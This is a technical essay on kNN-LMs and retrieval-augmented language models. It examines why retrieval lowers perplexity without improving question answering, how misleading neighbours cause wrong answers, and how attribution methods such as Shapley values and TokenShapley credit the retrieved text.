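A neighbor can share a name, a subject and a phrase with the query and still be followed by the wrong word. A few such neighbors do little harm to a model's average performance when it predicts ordinary text, but one wrong word can spoil its answer to a question. Geng, Zhao and Rush (2025), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, therefore tested whether the lower perplexity of a kNN-LM leads to better answers.

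The researchers built kNN-LMs on three open models, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, each with two datastores. The Wiki datastore has 610 million tokens, but nearly three quarters come from news articles and less than a quarter from WikiText-103. The Math datastore has 200 million tokens from 3,940 textbooks. For each model and datastore, they chose the settings that gave the lowest perplexity and kept them for every other task. The mixing weight λ was 0.2 for Llama-2 and 0.1 for the other two models.

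### Lower perplexity without better answers

Each datastore lowered perplexity on text of its own kind. The filtered columns leave out every test document that shares an eight-token sequence with any document in the datastore.

| Model | WikiText-103 | WikiText-103, filtered | Mathematics | Mathematics, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 10.63 → 9.74 | 13.63 → 13.45 | 7.90 → 7.23 | 12.06 → 11.10 |
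| Llama-3-8B | 9.70 → 9.32 | 13.50 → 13.16 | 5.36 → 5.22 | 7.77 → 7.61 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.72 → 9.29 | 12.58 → 12.72 | 5.64 → 5.59 | 8.29 → 8.32 |

With Llama-2, the perplexity reduction from retrieval on WikiText-103 shrank from 8.4% to 1.3% after filtering, while the reduction on mathematics stayed near 8%. Mistral did slightly worse with retrieval than without it on both filtered sets, although Geng and colleagues write that kNN-LMs still had lower perplexity. This test nearly repeats the filtering experiment of Drozdov and colleagues on newer models, but it removes test documents instead of stored text, so the filtered and unfiltered scores come from different texts.

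The researchers then tried nine simple classification tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive or what an article is about. Across the three models, the Wiki datastore raised the score in 18 of 27 comparisons and lowered it in five. Most changes were smaller than one percentage point. The largest was Llama-3's drop from 70.8% to 61.4% in judging whether one sentence follows from another.

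On eleven harder benchmarks, the same datastore lowered the score in 27 of 33 comparisons. The table shows six of them.

| Benchmark | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 23.2 → 22.5 | 23.6 → 24.0 | 20.6 → 20.6 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 22.7 → 22.5 | 25.1 → 24.5 | 21.0 → 20.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 41.8 → 38.3 | 44.9 → 43.9 | 46.4 → 46.2 |
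| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 57.0 → 56.2 | 55.8 → 53.8 | 58.8 → 57.4 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 14.8 → 12.1 | 45.7 → 44.3 | 36.3 → 36.5 |
| Winogrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 69.4 → 70.3 | 74.0 → 74.0 | 74.2 → 74.7 |

The falls are consistent but small, averaging 0.3 to 0.7 points depending on the model. The paper's text reports a three-point fall on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, but its table shows less than one point with this datastore. Geng and colleagues describe the result as a failure of reasoning. That description fits HotpotQA and GSM8K better than Natural Questions, where many questions are about a single fact.

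### What the misleading neighbors share with the question

The clearest case of misleading wording is a question about Copsi, an earl who lived in a town where two rivers meet. The prompt ends with "The two rivers are". The town is York, and one retrieved passage about York continues with "Ouse", which is correct. Another passage, about a publisher called Two Rivers Press, continues with "founded". In the printed example, the probability based on the neighbors is 0.15 for "founded" and 0.04 for "Ouse".

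An appendix lists more cases, including several in which the language model was right on its own but retrieval made it wrong. When asked to name the largest supermarket chain in the UK, which is Tesco, the kNN-LM answered Asda.

| End of the stored context | Next token |
|---|---|
| "Supermarket giant" | Asda |
| "the Big Four supermarkets:" | Tesco |
| "supermarket retailer" | Morris (the start of "Morrisons") |

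All three contexts share the question's subject and lead up to the name of a chain, but none is about which chain is largest. Geng and colleagues conclude that kNN-LMs are "sensitive to the syntax but not the semantics" of a question. This case supports a narrower claim. The search matched some of the meaning, since it found passages about British supermarkets and "giant" is close in meaning to "largest", but it did not distinguish the single largest chain from the several that could be called giants.

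Another question asks which actor starred in the television series *Stargate SG-1* and made a guest appearance in *Twin Peaks*. The answer is Don S. Davis, but the kNN-LM answered Michael Shanks. The three printed neighbors are all about *Stargate SG-1* and continue with "Christopher", "Jack" and "Michael". They match the name of one series and the need for a person's name, but not the *Twin Peaks* condition. Adding up votes could favor an actor who appears in the cast lists of both series, but these neighbors cover only one.

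A third question describes a four-engine heavy bomber from 1938, and the correct answer is the B-17. The printed neighbors are about surviving wartime aircraft, and each ends with "B-". One continues with "17" and two with "25", and the kNN-LM answered "The B-25 Mitchell", a two-engine plane. The shared letter and general subject were enough to bring these passages close, but the number of engines and the date had no visible effect. Geng and colleagues think the search favors names that are frequent in the datastore. That would agree with what Nishida and colleagues found for frequent tokens, but Geng and colleagues don't count how often either plane occurs.

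A single matching first name is sometimes enough to produce a wrong answer. The kNN-LM generated "Terry Gilliam" when asked whether Annie Morton or Terry Richardson is older. Two of the neighbors end with "Terry" and continue with "Gilliam", the surname of a film director who isn't mentioned in the question.

Irrelevant neighbors can also lead to a correct answer. In one sentiment task, Llama-2 classified a comment that begins "humorous, artsy, and even cute" by completing "The sentence has a tone that is". The correct label is positive. Llama-2 predicted negative both by itself and with the Wiki datastore, but positive with the Math datastore.

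| Datastore | Subjects of the printed neighbors | Next words |
|---|---|---|
| Wiki | A speaker's delivery, an author's tone, a narrator's language | bitter, fun, honest |
| Math | A philosophical term, the coding of data, a theorem | different, positive, good |

The mathematical passages resemble the query only in that a descriptive word comes next. The one followed by "good" describes something as neither bad nor good. Because several words count toward each label, stray words of approval can change the result. The researchers call this success coincidental, and anyone who thought these passages justified the answer would be badly misled. In an earlier version of the paper, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) concluded that a kNN-LM's correct answers often result from spurious correlations. The published conclusion omits that claim, and a single printed example couldn't have shown how often this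 happens.

### How strong the evidence about meaning is

According to the paper's introduction, this appendix shows that kNN-LMs are insensitive to semantic information. The evidence is a set of examples that the researchers chose and interpreted. They print three of up to 2,048 neighbors for each question and don't give the weights. We therefore can't tell how much "Supermarket giant" contributed to the wrong answer, or how often such errors occur.

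A direct test would change "largest" to "smallest" or "oldest", leave the rest of the question alone and check whether the neighbors change. Geng and colleagues didn't run this test. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* found that neighbors with the right sentence structure helped most. That result doesn't settle the matter either, because the task was to recognize grammatical sentences, which depends on structure.

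### Putting the answers in the datastore

A kNN-LM could fail because its datastore lacks the answer. To rule this out, Geng and colleagues built datastores from the training and test questions of three benchmarks, with the answers included, so that the correct answer was always among the neighbors.

| Benchmark | Perplexity | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenbookQA | 255.76 → 9.41 | 55.8 → 95.6 |
| Natural Questions | 112.56 → 8.91 | 23.6 → 46.4 |
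| HotpotQA | 158.26 → 8.15 | 25.1 → 49.9 |

The researchers take the low scores on the last two benchmarks as evidence that bad retrieval doesn't fully explain the failures. They also describe the result as an upper bound on how well kNN-LMs can reason. But a model needs little reasoning when the datastore contains the question with its answer. The mixing formula is also a simpler explanation for the failures.

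Suppose the neighbors give all their votes to the correct token. If the language model gives that token a probability p and its own favorite wrong token a probability q, the mixture ranks the correct token first only if

$$\lambda+(1-\lambda)p>(1-\lambda)q \qquad\text{or}\qquad q-p<\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$$

With λ at 0.1, if the model gives the wrong token a probability more than 11 percentage points above that of the neighbors' token, even a unanimous vote can't change the top prediction.

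The paper doesn't give λ for this test, but the scores without retrieval are those of Llama-3, which had a λ of 0.1 in the other experiments, and the perplexities fit that value. If the neighbors all had the correct token as their next token, and the model gave that token almost no probability, the mixture would give it a probability of about 0.1, for a perplexity of about 10. The reported perplexities are between 8 and 9.5, so the neighbors probably almost always had the correct token.

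This would also explain why OpenbookQA did so much better. It is a multiple-choice test, so the correct option only needs a higher probability than the other options, and raising its probability from almost nothing to 0.1 is usually enough. On the other two benchmarks the model writes its own answer, so the correct token needs a higher probability than every other token in the vocabulary. The test therefore seems to show mostly that a small λ keeps the neighbors from changing the model's answer. A larger λ might have raised the scores, but the paper reports no run with one.

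Geng and colleagues varied λ with the ordinary Wiki datastore, along with the temperature and the number of neighbors, to find the values that gave the correct answers the highest probability on a small set of examples. The best λ was between 0.09 and 0.22 for three sentiment tasks, but 0 for OpenbookQA, Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

A best value of 0 is a strong result. If v is the neighbors' probability for a correct token and p is the model's, then raising λ slightly above 0 changes the average log-probability at the rate

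$$\text{average}\left(\frac{v}{p}\right)-1$$

The best weight on the neighbors, λ, can be 0 only if the ratio of the neighbors' probability for the correct token to the model's averages no more than 1. A single token to which the neighbors gave more than 100 times the model's probability would outweigh 99 tokens to which they gave none. So on these examples, the neighbors can hardly ever have given much probability to a correct answer that the model gave very little.

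Two things limit the comparison with sentiment tasks. Those tasks accept several words for each label, and the search for λ used whichever word scored best, which makes retrieval look more helpful. The search also tested each λ on all the questions in a benchmark together. Drozdov and colleagues had lowered perplexity by relying more on the neighbors when the closest one was very close, and their method might help with questions that have a good match.

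### Separating search errors from model errors

In *Can Retriever-Augmented Language Models Reason?*, BehnamGhader, Miret and Reddy (2022) tried to work out how many wrong answers come from the search and how many from the model that uses its results. Their main dataset, EntailmentBank, has science questions whose answers follow from several short statements. Each question comes with up to 25 statements, and up to 12 of them are needed to answer it. Most of the others mention the same things as the question but don't help to answer it.

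For example, one question asks what type of body Phobos is. The answer, a moon, follows from "Phobos orbits Mars", "Mars is a kind of planet" and "Moons orbit planets". The last two share almost no words with the question, while a useless statement about whom Phobos is named after shares its most distinctive word, "Phobos". Even when the researchers set the number of retrieved statements to the number needed, the best retriever, Contriever, had an accuracy of only 47%. The kNN-LM's search did 16 points worse on questions than on sentences with a missing word, which are closer to what its language model was trained on.

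Finding the right statement doesn't guarantee a right answer either. In one test, a kNN-LM had to complete "The mass of earth causes the pull of gravity on" with either "earth" or "newton". Its stored statements included "The mass of a planet causes the pull of gravity on that planet" and "Earth is a kind of planet", but it chose "newton". The first statement matches the prompt almost word for word up to the missing word, but its next word is "that", so it adds nothing to the probability of "earth". A person would replace "a planet" with "earth", but counting votes for stored next words doesn't include that step.

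BehnamGhader and colleagues then counted errors for Flan-T5, a Google model that reads the retrieved statements as part of its input. They used Contriever to retrieve the statements, again with the right number of statements.

| Retrieved statements | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| All the necessary ones | 17 (34%) | 33 |
| At least one missing | 54 (19%) | 236 |

They attribute more of the failures to the retriever. It missed a statement for 85% of the questions, but fixing these misses might not help much. If complete retrieval raised the success rate in the second row from 19% to 34%, about 45 of the 269 wrong answers would become right. That may be an overestimate, because the questions with complete retrieval were probably easier.

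Some answers counted as wrong were correct. The score depends on shared words, so a correct answer in different words gets a lower score. In a separate check of 50 answers that Flan-T5 gave from a single sufficient statement, 32% were correct but had low scores.

This version of Flan-T5 had about 250 million parameters. The largest version, with 11 billion, scored 51.8 when it had to combine statements and 59.7 when it was given one statement that contained the answer, so size closes much of the gap. Newer systems still have the problem, though. *MemFail* (2026), a test of memory systems for language models, describes a case in which the system retrieves a note that someone makes bookmarks only in autumn, but the model answers "maybe" when asked about March.

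### Larger datastores and trained retrievers

Geng and colleagues' datastore contained only a small part of Wikipedia, the source of Natural Questions and HotpotQA. *MLP Memory* repeats both tests with a 2021 copy of Wikipedia, about five billion tokens, and a λ of 0.1. Llama-2's scores changed by less than 0.1 points, while Mistral's rose by 0.4 on Natural Questions and 0.2 on HotpotQA. A small datastore is therefore probably not the main reason retrieval failed to help. But with such a small λ, even good neighbors would often leave the answer unchanged.

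The same researchers trained a network to reproduce the next-word probabilities computed from the neighbors, so that the model no longer needs a datastore when it answers. This raised scores on Natural Questions by 3.9 points for Llama-2 and 4.6 for Mistral. Perhaps the network learned what many neighbors have in common and ignored accidental matches. But the researchers also trained it on the actual next words and tuned its λ for each task, while keeping the kNN-LM's λ fixed, and these differences could also explain the gain. *Memory Decoder at Scale* (2026) uses a similar method and also retrieves no text at prediction time.

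All of these kNN-LM results come from models with at most eight billion parameters, released in 2024 or earlier. No one appears to have published the same tests on a kNN-LM built from one of the much stronger models that now exist. A stronger model would need less help with these questions and might also represent a condition such as "largest" more clearly in its hidden states.

Newer retrievers, which are trained specifically for search, still make similar mistakes. The eight that Fayyaz and colleagues tested nearly always chose a document that repeats a name over one that contains the answer. For a question about who published the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the misleading document gives the title three times and adds only that the game received mixed reviews.

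Fayyaz and colleagues also measured how these documents affected the answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It answered 93.6% of questions correctly when given the document with the answer, but was only about as accurate with the misleading document as with none. When the researchers added a false answer to the misleading document, the retrievers preferred that document every time, and GPT-4o did worse than with no document. A stronger language model can therefore still fail if the search selects text because it repeats names.

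Shared wording isn't the only cause of such errors. Avigad and colleagues tested retrievers with a query for Mukul Roy's country of citizenship, for which the expected answer is India. One passage, "Mukul Roy has citizenship in Bulgaria", is about citizenship but gives a different country. The other, "Mukul Roy died in India", names the expected country but doesn't answer the question. On 1,000 such pairs, Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked the passage that didn't answer the question higher 65% of the time, compared with 37% for DPR, a much older retriever.

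The difference between the two retrievers may not mean much, because each had its own examples, chosen so that its underlying network favored the usual answer. The rates also varied from 0% to 100% depending on the relation in the question. But in the Mukul Roy example, the passage about Bulgaria shares more words with the question, including "citizenship". A retriever that ranks the passage about India higher is ranking by something other than shared wording, and that passage still doesn't answer the question.

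## How much of a prediction its neighbors account for

For a kNN-LM, we can calculate how much of any predicted probability comes from the neighbors. Writing out the vote inside the mixing formula gives one term for the language model and one for each neighbor that holds the word:

$$p(y \mid x) = (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x) + \sum_{i:\,v_i=y}\lambda w_i$$

The terms add up exactly to the final probability, so the neighbors' share of it is

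$$\frac{\lambda\,p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x)}{\lambda\,p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x)}$$

The table applies this to the five cases that Khandelwal and colleagues printed, with λ at 0.25.

| Next word | Neighbors' vote | Model alone | Final probability | Neighbors' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| honour (Anzac Day) | 0.995 | 0.025 | 0.27 | 93% |
| development (Warbrick) | 0.998 | 0.124 | 0.34 | 73% |
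| develops (the mushroom) | 0.031 | 0.007 | 0.013 | 60% |
| Carmen | 0.624 | 0.167 | 0.28 | 55% |
| 1998 (the U2 tour) | 0.959 | 0.503 | 0.62 | 39% |

The vote for "1998" is almost unanimous, but the neighbors' share of the final probability is the smallest of the five because the model already gave that word a probability of one half. At this λ, the neighbors supply more than half of the final probability only if their vote for the word is more than three times the model's own probability. Their share can also be large when the final probability is very small, as with "develops".

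The neighbors' contribution can also be split by individual neighbor. Of the 39% for "1998", 38 points come from the one passage about the same tour. For "Carmen", the Mahler sentence supplies 32% of the final probability and the passage about the London theatre 6%. Neighbors that the paper doesn't print supply another 18%, about a third of the neighbors' total contribution.

The shares also depend on λ, which researchers tune for a whole collection. Khandelwal and colleagues found that 0.65 worked best when a model trained on Wikipedia searched a datastore of books. For the same retrieved text, the neighbors' share for "Carmen" would be 87% with that value and 29% with 0.1, the value that Geng and colleagues used for two newer models.

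A neighbor's share is different from the change that retrieval makes. With retrieval off, the model contributes its full probability instead of three quarters of it, so the change is

$$p(y \mid x)-p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x)=\lambda\bigl(p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x)-p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x)\bigr)$$

Retrieval raises the probabilities of "Carmen" and "1998" by the same amount, 0.114, but the neighbors supply 55% of the final probability for "Carmen" and 39% for "1998". In the example from Wang and colleagues, retrieval lowered the probability of "people" from 0.26 to 0.23, even though the neighbors supplied about 15% of the final probability.

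### Deleting a neighbor

Another way to measure a neighbor's effect is to delete it and predict again. In the worked example with three neighbors, the closest one contributes 0.176 of the 0.31 probability for "Carmen". Deleting it lowers the probability to about 0.16, a drop of 0.155. The drop is smaller than 0.176 because the remaining neighbors' weights are rescaled to add up to 1, which raises the other "Carmen" neighbor's weight from 3.5% to 12%.

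If nothing takes the deleted neighbor's place, the drop for a neighbor that holds the word y is

$$\lambda\,w_i\,\frac{1-p_{\text{kNN}}(y \mid x)}{1-w_i}$$

When all the neighbors hold the same word, the numerator is 0 and deleting any one of them changes nothing, even though each has its own term in the split. Conversely, the "opera" neighbor adds nothing to the probability of "Carmen", but deleting it would raise that probability from 0.31 to 0.38.

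In the published "Carmen" case, the Mahler sentence contributes 0.089 of the final probability, but deleting it would lower that probability by only 0.052. In the Anzac Day case, deleting the top neighbor would shift almost all its weight to the next one, a passage about people gathering at a house in Memphis on the anniversary of a death. That passage continues with "celebrate" and had a weight of 0.0086. Judging from the printed weights, the probability of "honour" would fall to about 0.02, slightly less than the model gave it without retrieval, and that of "celebrate" would rise by nearly 0.25.

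In a real search, the next-closest stored context would replace the deleted neighbor. This matters little with 1,024 neighbors, because the replacement is the farthest and gets at most 1/1,024 of the weight. It can matter more with three. In the worked example, if the replacement also held "Carmen" and were as close as the farthest of the original three, the probability after the deletion would be 0.18 instead of 0.16.

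Near-duplicates have a much larger effect. Suppose the datastore holds a second copy of the closest passage, at the same distance. The probability of "Carmen" is then 0.34, and deleting one copy lowers it to 0.31, a drop of 0.027 instead of 0.155. A test that deletes one entry at a time would therefore make both copies look unimportant. To measure what a text contributes, researchers have to delete all its versions together.

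When Xu, Alon and Neubig deleted datastore entries at random, perplexity rose almost linearly with the number removed. Retrieval from only 5% of the entries still did better than no retrieval. The average gain therefore doesn't depend on a small set of entries, although particular predictions may.

Deletion also leaves the language model unchanged. If the model trained on a deleted passage, the passage could still affect the prediction through the model's parameters. It could also affect the distances to the remaining neighbors, because the same parameters produce the vectors. Removing all of the passage's influence would require retraining the model without it.

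*SILO Language Models* avoids most of this problem because its model never trained on the Harry Potter novels. Without retrieval, that model had an average perplexity of 17.4 on them. Pythia, a model of similar size trained on the collection the novels came from, had an average of 10.1. Pythia had also seen many other modern books, so not all of the difference comes from these seven. But deleting the novels from a datastore would affect a model like Pythia much less than the SILO model.

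### Gains without retrieved text

The split accounts for all of a kNN-LM's probability, but we can't tell from it whether the model could have improved as much without retrieving anything. Xu, Alon and Neubig investigated this by asking why a datastore helps even when it contains only text the model has already trained on.

The researchers noted that the neighbors' vote resembles an ordinary output layer, except that it uses one vector for each stored token instead of one for each word, which meant about 5,000 times as many vectors in their experiment. They could therefore turn one design into the other a step at a time. The table gives their results on WikiText-103.

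| What they mixed with the model's own prediction | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.75 |
| A new output layer reading the final vector | 20.69 |
| A new output layer reading the vector from before the last feed-forward network | 20.35 |
| Neighbors from an exact search, with exact distances | 19.74 |
| Neighbors from an approximate search, with exact distances | 19.67 |
| Neighbors from an approximate search, with approximate distances | 19.17 |

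Xu, Alon and Neubig report that the better of the two output layers, neither of which uses retrieval, achieves 55% of the gain from retrieval. The figures in their tables give 53% or 54%, depending on how the search measures similarity.

The researchers attribute another 2.6% reduction in perplexity to approximate search. Most of the difference in the table comes from the approximate distances rather than from finding different neighbors. These runs used a temperature of 1. With the best temperature for each version, exact distances did better than approximate ones with the full datastore, so the approximate distances may have helped mainly by changing how much more weight the closest neighbors get. Approximate neighbors still did slightly better than exact ones after this adjustment. In some settings, the choice of temperature alone changed perplexity by up to 3.7%.

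These effects overlap, so they can't be added up to explain the whole gain. But they show that a good part of the gain depends on choices that aren't visible in the retrieved text, such as which layer the vector comes from and how the program scales the distances.

Xu, Alon and Neubig also tested several other explanations for the gain, all of which failed. Like Khandelwal and colleagues, they gained almost nothing by mixing in a copy of the model that had memorized its training text. Training a new model on the original model's probabilities, instead of on single correct words, didn't help either. The gain also didn't come from the vote giving most words a probability of zero, since keeping only the model's own top 32 to 1,024 words and mixing the result back in brought no improvement.

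One of these failed attempts nearly separated the retrieved words from their weights by keeping the words that the search found but ignoring the distances. This lowered perplexity by at most 0.5, compared with nearly 2 for the full vote, so most of the vote's benefit depends on the weights.

They also asked whether a datastore merely acts as a second language model. Adding a second language model had given a slightly larger gain than adding the datastore. But when they combined up to four predictors, the combinations that included the datastore were clearly better than those made only of language models, so retrieval must add something that another language model doesn't.

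### Is the output layer too limited?

Xu, Alon and Neubig suspected that an output layer can't express some of the distributions that a datastore can, a limit known as the softmax bottleneck. Chiang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On Retrieval Augmentation and the Limitations of Language Model Training*, tested this directly. They left a trained output layer as it was and searched, for each prediction, for an input vector that would make it reproduce the kNN-LM's distribution:

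$$z^{*}=\arg\min_{z}\ \text{KL}\bigl(f(z)\,\|\,p_{\text{kNN-LM}}\bigr)$$

Here f is the output layer, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. The model alone had a perplexity of 20.13, and the kNN-LM had 16.92. With the vectors found this way, the output layer reached 16.76. The output layer can therefore express the better predictions, but the earlier layers don't supply the vectors it needs.

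Chiang and colleagues propose that part of the reason is that training sentences mix useful and irrelevant details. They trained GPT-2 XL on sentences about invented villagers. Each sentence named a villager, added an unrelated description and then named the villager's child. When they left out the description in the test, the model often failed to give the child's name a high probability. Adding a datastore made from the same sentences helped. Here, a retrieved sentence about the right villager would contain the child's name.

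But even here a datastore wasn't necessary. The researchers trained a small network to predict the stored next token from the stored vector, then mixed its predictions with the model's. On the village sentences, adding the network lowered perplexity from 19.66 to 10.76, while adding the datastore lowered it to 17.69. On Wikipedia text, the datastore did better. The network lowered perplexity to 18.68, achieving 45% of the datastore's gain with less than 4% of the storage. Chiang and colleagues conclude that it is still not fully clear why retrieval helps.

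Later networks can predict text better than the neighbors they learn from. *Memory Decoder* trains a network of 124 million parameters to reproduce the neighbors' votes and predict the actual next words. Added to the smallest GPT-2, this network lowered perplexity on WikiText-103 from 24.89 to 13.36, compared with 15.62 for a kNN-LM. It also beat the kNN-LM with each of the three larger GPT-2 models. GPT-2 hadn't trained on Wikipedia, and continuing the smallest model's training on WikiText-103 alone lowered its perplexity to 14.76. Much of the gain in this experiment therefore comes from learning the collection, which requires no lookup at prediction time.

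*Memory Decoder at Scale* extends the method to networks of up to 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. Adding the largest network to a 410-million-parameter Pythia model raised its average score on 17 benchmarks from 29.9 to 37.3, about the same as the score of a 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. Stored contexts shaped these networks during training, but there are no retrieved neighbors to examine for a particular prediction.

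A kNN-LM's neighbors still contribute to its predictions. When it predicts "Carmen", 55% of the probability comes from them. The ablations test what else could have produced a similar improvement, and they give only averages. Xu, Alon and Neubig also calculated the perplexity of an ideal mixture that used the better of the two predictions for each token. It was 14.2 with the datastore and 17.0 with the new output layer. No real system could choose this well, because it would have to know the next word. But the gap suggests that on some tokens the neighbors help much more than a trained layer can.

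A newer design gives up the exact split as well as the neighbors. Han, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Lookups to Lessons*, observe that a network trained only to copy the neighbors' vote may override answers that the language model had right. They train a network on the combined prediction instead. Its targets come from the same language model after it has read passages found by BM25. At prediction time there are no passages, and the network's output s(y) adjusts the model's scores before the softmax:

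$$p(y \mid x)\ \propto\ p_{\text{LM}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\bigl(\gamma\,s(y)\bigr)$$

The constant γ sets the strength of the adjustment. Because the two factors are multiplied, no part of the final probability comes from the network alone. With a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model, this method changed 21% fewer correct answers to wrong ones than a network trained on neighbors' votes did, and it corrected 11% more wrong answers.

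### Models that read their passages

RETRO's output can't be divided exactly between the model and the retrieved text either, nor can the output of a system that puts retrieved text in the prompt. *SILO Language Models* compares voting with adding a passage to the prompt on eight collections. Voting lowered the average perplexity from 19.0 without retrieval to 12.0, and adding a passage to the prompt lowered it to 16.9. These averages measure the benefit of the whole search. To find out what one passage did, researchers have to remove or replace it and run the model again.

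Removing one passage at a time gives misleading results when two passages contain the same information. Suppose RETRO gives "Publishers Weekly" a probability of 0.6 when both of its passages mention the magazine, 0.55 with either passage alone, and 0.1 with neither. Removing one passage lowers the probability by only 0.05, so each looks nearly useless. Adding one passage when there are none raises it by 0.45. Averaging these two changes gives each passage 0.25, and together they account for the whole increase of 0.5.

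The result also depends on what replaces the passage. An empty passage tests whether the model used anything in the original. An unrelated passage also tests whether the model can ignore irrelevant text, since that text may itself lower the probability. If only the magazine's name were changed, the rest of the passage would still describe a novel's reception, so a shift in probability to the new name would show that RETRO copies the name from the passage.

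### Crediting context tokens with TokenShapley

The average in the magazine example is a Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. It averages what a player adds to every possible group of the others. For N context tokens, the value of token z is

$$\phi_z=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\ \underset{|S|=k}{\text{average}}\ \bigl[v(S\cup\{z\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

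where S is a group of k other tokens and v(S) is the result that this group achieves. The number of groups doubles with every added token, so running a language model on all of them is impossible for a text of ordinary length.

*TokenShapley* gets around this by replacing the language model with a nearest-neighbor lookup, which allows an efficient exact calculation. When a model has answered a question using a document, the method stores each token of the document with a vector for the words before it, as a kNN-LM does. For each token of the answer, it searches with the question and the answer so far. A group of stored tokens scores 1 if the nearest neighbors within it favor the token the model wrote, and 0 otherwise. The method credits a whole sentence with the sum of its tokens' values.

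All the published experiments use a single nearest neighbor, so a group scores 1 only if its closest member has the right token. If an empty group scores 0, this rule assigns credit among the three neighbors in the "Carmen" example quite differently from the kNN-LM's vote.

| Neighbor | Contribution to the vote for "Carmen" | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Carmen, distance 1 | 0.705 | 0.83 |
| opera, distance 2 | 0 | −0.17 |
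| Carmen, distance 4 | 0.035 | 0.33 |

The farthest neighbor gets a third of the credit because it would give the right word if the other two were absent. "Opera" gets a negative value because, if the closest neighbor were absent, it would be used instead of the farthest, which has the right word. Only the order of the distances matters, so moving the farthest neighbor from 4 to 400 would change nothing.

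The researchers tested on two collections whether the method finds the passage that people had marked as the source of particular words in an answer. They compared it with an earlier method that matches hidden states, and they report both the scores from their own run of that method and its originally published scores. The table gives the percentage of correct passages.

| Collection and model | *TokenShapley* | Earlier method, rerun | Earlier method, as published |
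|---|---|---|---|
| QuoteSum, Llama-3 | 92.5 | 83.9 | – |
| QuoteSum, Mistral | 92.2 | 80.7 | 90.0 |
| QuoteSum, Yi | 91.3 | 75.6 | 89.2 |
| Verifiability-Granular, Llama-3 | 82.2 | 70.8 | – |
| Verifiability-Granular, Mistral | 84.8 | 71.3 | 77.7 |
| Verifiability-Granular, Yi | 84.8 | 61.5 | 77.6 |

The abstract reports an improvement of 11 to 23%, which matches the reruns on the second collection. Compared with the published scores, the method leads by about two points on QuoteSum and seven on Verifiability-Granular, which has only 197 examples. It also scored 100% at finding values in a list of random keys, but an exact string search would score 100% on that task too.

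Agreement with human labels shows that the method finds suitable citations, but not that the cited passages influenced the model. A language model may have the answer in its parameters and produce it without the marked passage. Only one experiment tested influence. After the models summarized news articles, the researchers removed the sentences that the method had credited most and measured how far the log-probability of the same summary fell.

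| Method | Llama-3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| ContextCite, 64 samples | 1.38 | 1.48 |
| *TokenShapley* | 1.01 | 1.33 |
| ContextCite, 8 samples | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Earlier hidden-state method | 0.72 | 0.30 |

ContextCite removes random sets of sentences, measures how the language model's output changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results. With 64 such samples, it found more influential sentences than *TokenShapley* did. ContextCite has an advantage on this measure because its fitting procedure targets it directly. TokenShapley's lookup still did fairly well for a method that never runs the language model on altered text.

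The lookup can give positive credit only to a stored token identical to the one in the answer. A document that mentions "a dozen" eggs gets no credit for the "12" in an answer, even if the number came from that document. A sentence that supplies one step of an inference also gets no credit unless it shares tokens with the answer.

Identical tokens can also receive too much credit. In one example from the paper, the question is who had the most wins in the National Football League, and the answer is Tom Brady, with 220. *TokenShapley* gives most of the credit to the sentence that contains this fact, with a score of 16.8. The second-highest score, 2.83, goes to a sentence that contains "record for wins" but isn't in the human labels. The researchers suspect that the search mistakenly matched it because of the similar wording. The Shapley calculation is exact, but it divides credit only for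 the lookup's prediction and doesn't use the language model's own probabilities.

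## Whether a neighbor matched on wording is a reason for the prediction

Whether the Mahler sentence is a reason for predicting "Carmen" depends on what we mean by "reason". It is clearly a cause of the output, since it supplies 32% of a kNN-LM's final probability for that word. But its being about opera may not explain why the search picked it, and it is not evidence that "Carmen" is correct, because it contains nothing about Gauthier's debut.

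### Cause, selection and evidence

A neighbor is a cause of the output if it helped to produce it. Neighbors in a kNN-LM always do, because the mixing formula adds λwᵢ to the probability of each neighbor's stored word. But the contribution can be tiny. In the Warbrick example, the neighbor followed by "game" adds less than 0.00001 to the probability of that word.

It is harder to explain why a neighbor was selected. The squared distance that determines its rank is a sum over the coordinates of two vectors, with 4,096 terms in the kNN-LMs that Geng and colleagues built. None of the largest terms stands for a name, a topic or a phrase. Which terms are largest also depends on an arbitrary choice of axes, because rotating all the vectors together would change their coordinates but not the distances between them or the neighbors' weights. Xu, Alon and Neubig also got similar gains when they compared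 vectors by inner product instead of distance, so a neighbor's rank depends partly on a choice of formula that barely affects performance.

To decide whether a neighbor is evidence that the output is correct, we can ask how much more likely the search would be to return it if the output were correct than if it were wrong:

$$\frac{P(\text{search returns the passage} \mid \text{output correct})}{P(\text{search returns the passage} \mid \text{output wrong})}$$

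If the ratio is close to 1, the passage is almost no evidence either way. Newspapers would write "Supermarket giant Asda" whether or not Asda was the largest chain in the UK. An article that called Tesco the largest would be much better evidence, because few newspapers would print that if it were false. The kNN-LM formula has no term for this difference, so it gives both passages the same weight if they are equally close to the query.

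The correct word also depends on the task. When a model continues a newspaper article, the correct word is the article's next word, and "Asda" is a sensible guess after "Supermarket giant". When it answers a question, the answer has to be true. A neighbor can therefore be good evidence for continuing text, which is what kNN-LMs were designed to do, but poor evidence for answering a question.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

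In the doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) calls an explanation faithful if it reflects the model's underlying computation as closely as possible, and plausible if people find it understandable. A third property, utility, is whether the explanation helps people do what they are trying to do. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful, and people may then trust a prediction for the wrong reasons.

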